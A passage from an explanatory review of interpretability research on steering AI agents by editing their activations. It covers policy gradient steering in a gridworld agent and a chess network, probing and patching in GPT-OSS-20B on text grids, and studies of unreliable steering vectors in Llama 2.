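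If an agent relies entirely on the green grid, a yellow line and a green line look identical to it, so it has no preference for yellow that could be edited. This can't be the whole explanation, because an agent's choice between red and green lines accounted for only 56% of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek inferred all of this from behaviour, without editing activations. Still, their results suggest that an edit that works on one agent's "colour preference" could fail on another agent trained in exactly the same way.

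### Two routes in a network without a map

*Policy Gradient Steering* tests whether an edit can change how an agent gets to its goal. The agent has to cross a small grid to reach the goal on the other side, by either an upper or a lower route, each four moves long. Its original training rewarded only reaching the goal. Without an edit, the agent takes the upper route 43% of the time.

The network is fully connected, and its two hidden layers have only 32 units in total, none of which corresponds to a square. The editor therefore has nowhere to draw the upper route, whereas Bush and colleagues could draw arrows in the Sokoban agent.

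The researchers first tried existing methods. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) adds an averaged difference vector, here the activations on the wanted route minus those on the other route. COAST keeps the activation patterns typical of the wanted route and weakens those typical of the other. K-Steer trains a small classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart, then pushes the current activations towards the wanted label. The table shows how often the agent took the route each edit favoured.

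| Method | Upper route | Lower route |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No edit | 43% | 57% |
| Random vector | 45% | 57% |
| CAA | 41% | 52% |
| COAST | 49% | 51% |
| K-Steer | 45% | 56% |
| Policy gradient steering | 82% | 83% |
| Fine-tuning (further training of the weights) | 86% | 92% |

CAA fails because the agent makes its choice on the start square, and the network's activations depend only on the current square. A run that is about to go up and a run that is about to go down have identical activations there, so their difference is zero. The averages differ only because the later squares differ. The resulting vector encodes something like "on the upper row", which is a consequence of the choice, not its cause. The cheese vector in the maze didn't have this problem, because the two images already differed before the mouse moved.

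Policy gradient steering uses gradients instead of activations. A gradient tells us how a small change in each hidden unit would alter the probability of a given move. The researchers score each run, with +1 for the upper route and −1 for the lower, and compute

v = average of (score − baseline) · ∇_h log π(a | o)

where π(a | o) is the probability of the move a that the agent made on seeing o, h is the list of hidden activations, and the baseline is an average score that reduces noise. They then add v, multiplied by a strength, to the hidden activations at every step.

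At the start square, the network goes up with probability 0.42, down with 0.54 and right with 0.03. Its last layer gives each move a number, and a softmax turns these numbers into probabilities. The gradient for making "up" more likely is +0.58 on the number for up, −0.54 on the number for down and −0.03 on the number for right. For "down", it is −0.42, +0.46 and −0.03. The run that went up has a score of +1 and the run that went down has −1, so we subtract the second gradient from the first and get +1 for up, −1 for down and 0 for right. The two runs had the same activations but different moves, and the gradient reflects that difference. The network's weights then convert it into changes to the hidden units.

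One demonstration per route was enough to produce an 82% preference for the upper route. More data didn't reliably help. With 4 to 64 runs, the preference ranged from 71% to 86%.

The edit is the same on every square, and it has side effects. At the start square, it raised the probability of going up from 0.42 to 0.73. At the end of the upper row, where the agent should turn down towards the goal, the probability of going down fell from 0.93 to 0.75, and the probability of going up rose from 0.05 to 0.19. So the vector may partly encode "go up" instead of "take the upper route". Both mean going up at the start square, so telling them apart would require a grid where the upper route begins with a different move. The paper warns that a vector's effect on behaviour doesn't establish what the vector means.

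The method also offers a way around the trial-and-error search for strength that made the Heist edit so unpredictable. The researchers set a budget ε for how much the move probabilities may change on average and compute the strength as

α = √(2ε / (vᵀFv))

where F measures how sensitive the move probabilities are to each change in the activations. With a budget of 0.1, this gave an 80% preference for the upper route without any search over strengths. The formula is an approximation that holds for small changes, and the editor still has to choose which layers to edit. Editing either hidden layer alone worked almost as well as editing both.

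The researchers also applied the method to a convolutional network that plays chess, whose grids do line up with the board. They used 40 puzzles each for forks, pins and skewers, three tactics that can occur anywhere on the board. Adding the same number to every square of a channel worked better than adding a different number to each square, and it needs far fewer numbers. So even when a network's grids line up with the board, a goal without a fixed location seems to call for an edit that is the same on every square. The gain was modest but clear. On average, each tactic's vector multiplied the probability of the right move by about 1.5, and the three vectors together by about 2.2.

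### A goal given in words

A language model can also navigate a grid presented as text. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave such grids to GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model with public weights. Each square was one token, the unit of text that the model processes. They prompted the model to reach the goal square in as few steps as possible, and it wrote out some reasoning before each move.

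For each token, the model keeps a list of 2,880 activations, called the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. Arghal and colleagues trained probes on the last three tokens before the reasoning started. Each probe received these activations and a square's coordinates and predicted what the square contained. On 11×11 grids, a probe with a hidden layer was right for 75.7% of the squares and a linear probe for 39.1%. The probes located the agent and the goal to within two steps on average, even on the largest grids.

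The model therefore has a rough map that isn't divided into cells. In the Sokoban agent, a linear probe could read the plan for a square from just 32 activations at the matching cell. In this model, one shared set of activations holds information about all the squares, and extracting it takes a non-linear calculation.

The text offers something closer to an address, because each square has its own token. Arghal and colleagues tried to use this by patching, which is resampling for a language model:

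1. They took a 7×7 grid and made a copy with the agent or the goal in another place, so that no move was best in both.
2. They kept only cases in which the model made a best move in each grid.
3. They ran the model on one grid and replaced some of its activations with those from the other.
4. They checked whether the model's move changed.

They patched either the whole grid, only the tokens of the changed squares, or the tokens just before or just after the reasoning. They patched at layer 7, 15 or 23, from each grid into the other. The move never changed in 456 runs.

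Patching all layers at once, at either the grid tokens or the token just before the answer, did change the move. A control patch between two grids with the same best move left the move unchanged in 144 of 144 runs, so patching didn't simply break the model. But patching a square's token at every layer is nearly the same as rewriting that square in the prompt, so the result confirms that the model uses the grid without showing where the goal is stored.

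Patching one layer may not be enough because later tokens can read earlier ones at every layer. By layer 15, other tokens have already copied information about the goal from earlier layers, and patching layer 15 doesn't remove those copies.

### Readable but not reliably writable

The decision may also be stored in the written reasoning. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied the same model on a 9×9 grid with a key and a locked door. They stopped the model partway through its reasoning and made it choose a move immediately. On average, its preferred move stopped changing about halfway through.

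Editing the text easily changed the choice. Appending a sentence saying that the second-favourite move was correct made the model switch to it in every case where its probability for the move it eventually made was below 70%. Even when that probability was above 95%, the model switched 62.5% of the time. A neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases.

Editing the activations had much less effect. The researchers made these edits at the last 12 tokens of the reasoning, where a non-linear probe could predict quite well how decided the model was.

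| Edit to the activations of the last 12 reasoning tokens | Model switches to the intended move |
| --- | --- |
| Add a vector associated with the move | 3.6% |
| Add a random vector of the same length | 3.6% |
| Swap in a few directions from a run that favours the move | 0% |
| Swap in all the activations from such a run, at the best layer | 20.8% |

Okcu and colleagues conclude that the representation is "not reliably writable under the interventions tested". There are two reasons not to conclude more than this. The probe predicted how settled the model's choice was, whereas the edits tried to change which move it would choose, and information about how settled a choice is may not be enough to change it. They also had no steering vector already known to work on this model, so they couldn't check whether their procedure would have detected success.

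The experiments in both studies changed the goal's location or the next move, not the goal itself. Anyone can change this model's goal by rewriting the prompt, so a better target for an internal edit would be a preference that the prompt doesn't mention. Arghal and colleagues found one in grids with a key but no door. The key was useless, yet the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. They suspect that the model learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. Editing activations to remove this attraction would be the counterpart of subtracting the cheese vector, but they didn't try it.

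### Steering vectors in language models

Other work shows that adding a vector can change what a language model does. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested CAA on Llama 2 7B, a chat model from 2023, using 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about its personality and attitudes. Each question x has an answer y⁺ that fits the behaviour and an answer y⁻ that doesn't. For honesty, the question might be whether the sky is often blue, with yes as y⁺ and no as y⁻. The steering vector is

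s = average of [a(x, y⁺) − a(x, y⁻)]

where a is the residual stream at layer 13 on the answer token. The editor adds s at that layer while the model answers new questions.

With 250 training questions per behaviour, the vectors shifted the model towards the intended answers on average, but they shifted it the other way on about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3% for the best behaviour to 50% for the worst.

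A vector works well when the 250 differences that go into it point in similar directions and badly when they scatter, which explains much of the variation. A vector also works better when the activations for the two kinds of answer form separate clusters along it.

By this standard, "cheese" should be a poor steering direction in the maze agent. Cheese in two distant places changes different cells, so the two difference vectors barely overlap, and their average would mark both places at half strength. "Cheese at this place" is a much better direction, which fits how the cheese vector behaved.

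In the thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) argues that a single direction is often too simple to capture the intended behaviour. Braun also summarises earlier findings that strong steering can degrade a model's text and that vectors often transfer poorly to prompts unlike those used to produce them.

These results are compatible with the failures with GPT-OSS-20B. A trait such as agreeableness can push a model's answers the same way across many questions, but the right move in a grid depends on the particular grid, and the model has usually argued for a move before the vector acts. The studies also measured success differently. Braun and colleagues measured the change in the gap between the two answers' scores, so a shift from −3 to −1 counts as progress even though the model still gives the unwanted answer. Okcu and colleagues counted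 only cases in which the model switched to the intended move.

### What the editor has to supply

| Change the editor wants | Edit | What it requires | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mouse goes to a chosen square | Clamp one cell of channel 55 | The channel, the square's coordinates, one strength for all squares | Works well near the route to the corner, worse far from it |
| Agent takes the upper route | Policy gradient steering | Scored runs or one demonstration per route, gradients, a choice of layers, a strength | Upper route rises from 43% to 82% |
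| Model answers in line with a trait | CAA vector | 250 questions with paired answers, a layer, a strength | Average shift as intended, about a third of questions the wrong way |
| Model makes another move | Swap 12 tokens' activations | A second run that favours that move, a layer | 20.8% |
| Agent prefers another colour or shape | Not tried in these agents | Unknown | Unknown |

Finding channel 55 took work too, and someone would have to repeat it for a newly trained network. But once Mini and colleagues had found it, they could work out the cell for any target in the maze from the square's coordinates alone. A trained probe can take nearly as little work per square if the network has a map. In the smaller Sokoban agent, the same five vectors per question worked on all 64 squares.

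The vectors for routes and traits have no such rule. An editor can't derive the vector for agreeableness from the vector for honesty, so each new trait needs its own set of questions. Policy gradient steering needs only a few scored runs, but every new preference requires new scores and another gradient computation.

Coordinates don't determine how high a peak should be, so Mini and colleagues also had to find a strength by trial and error. But they could use the same strength for every square, whereas in Heist each kind of object needed its own offset.
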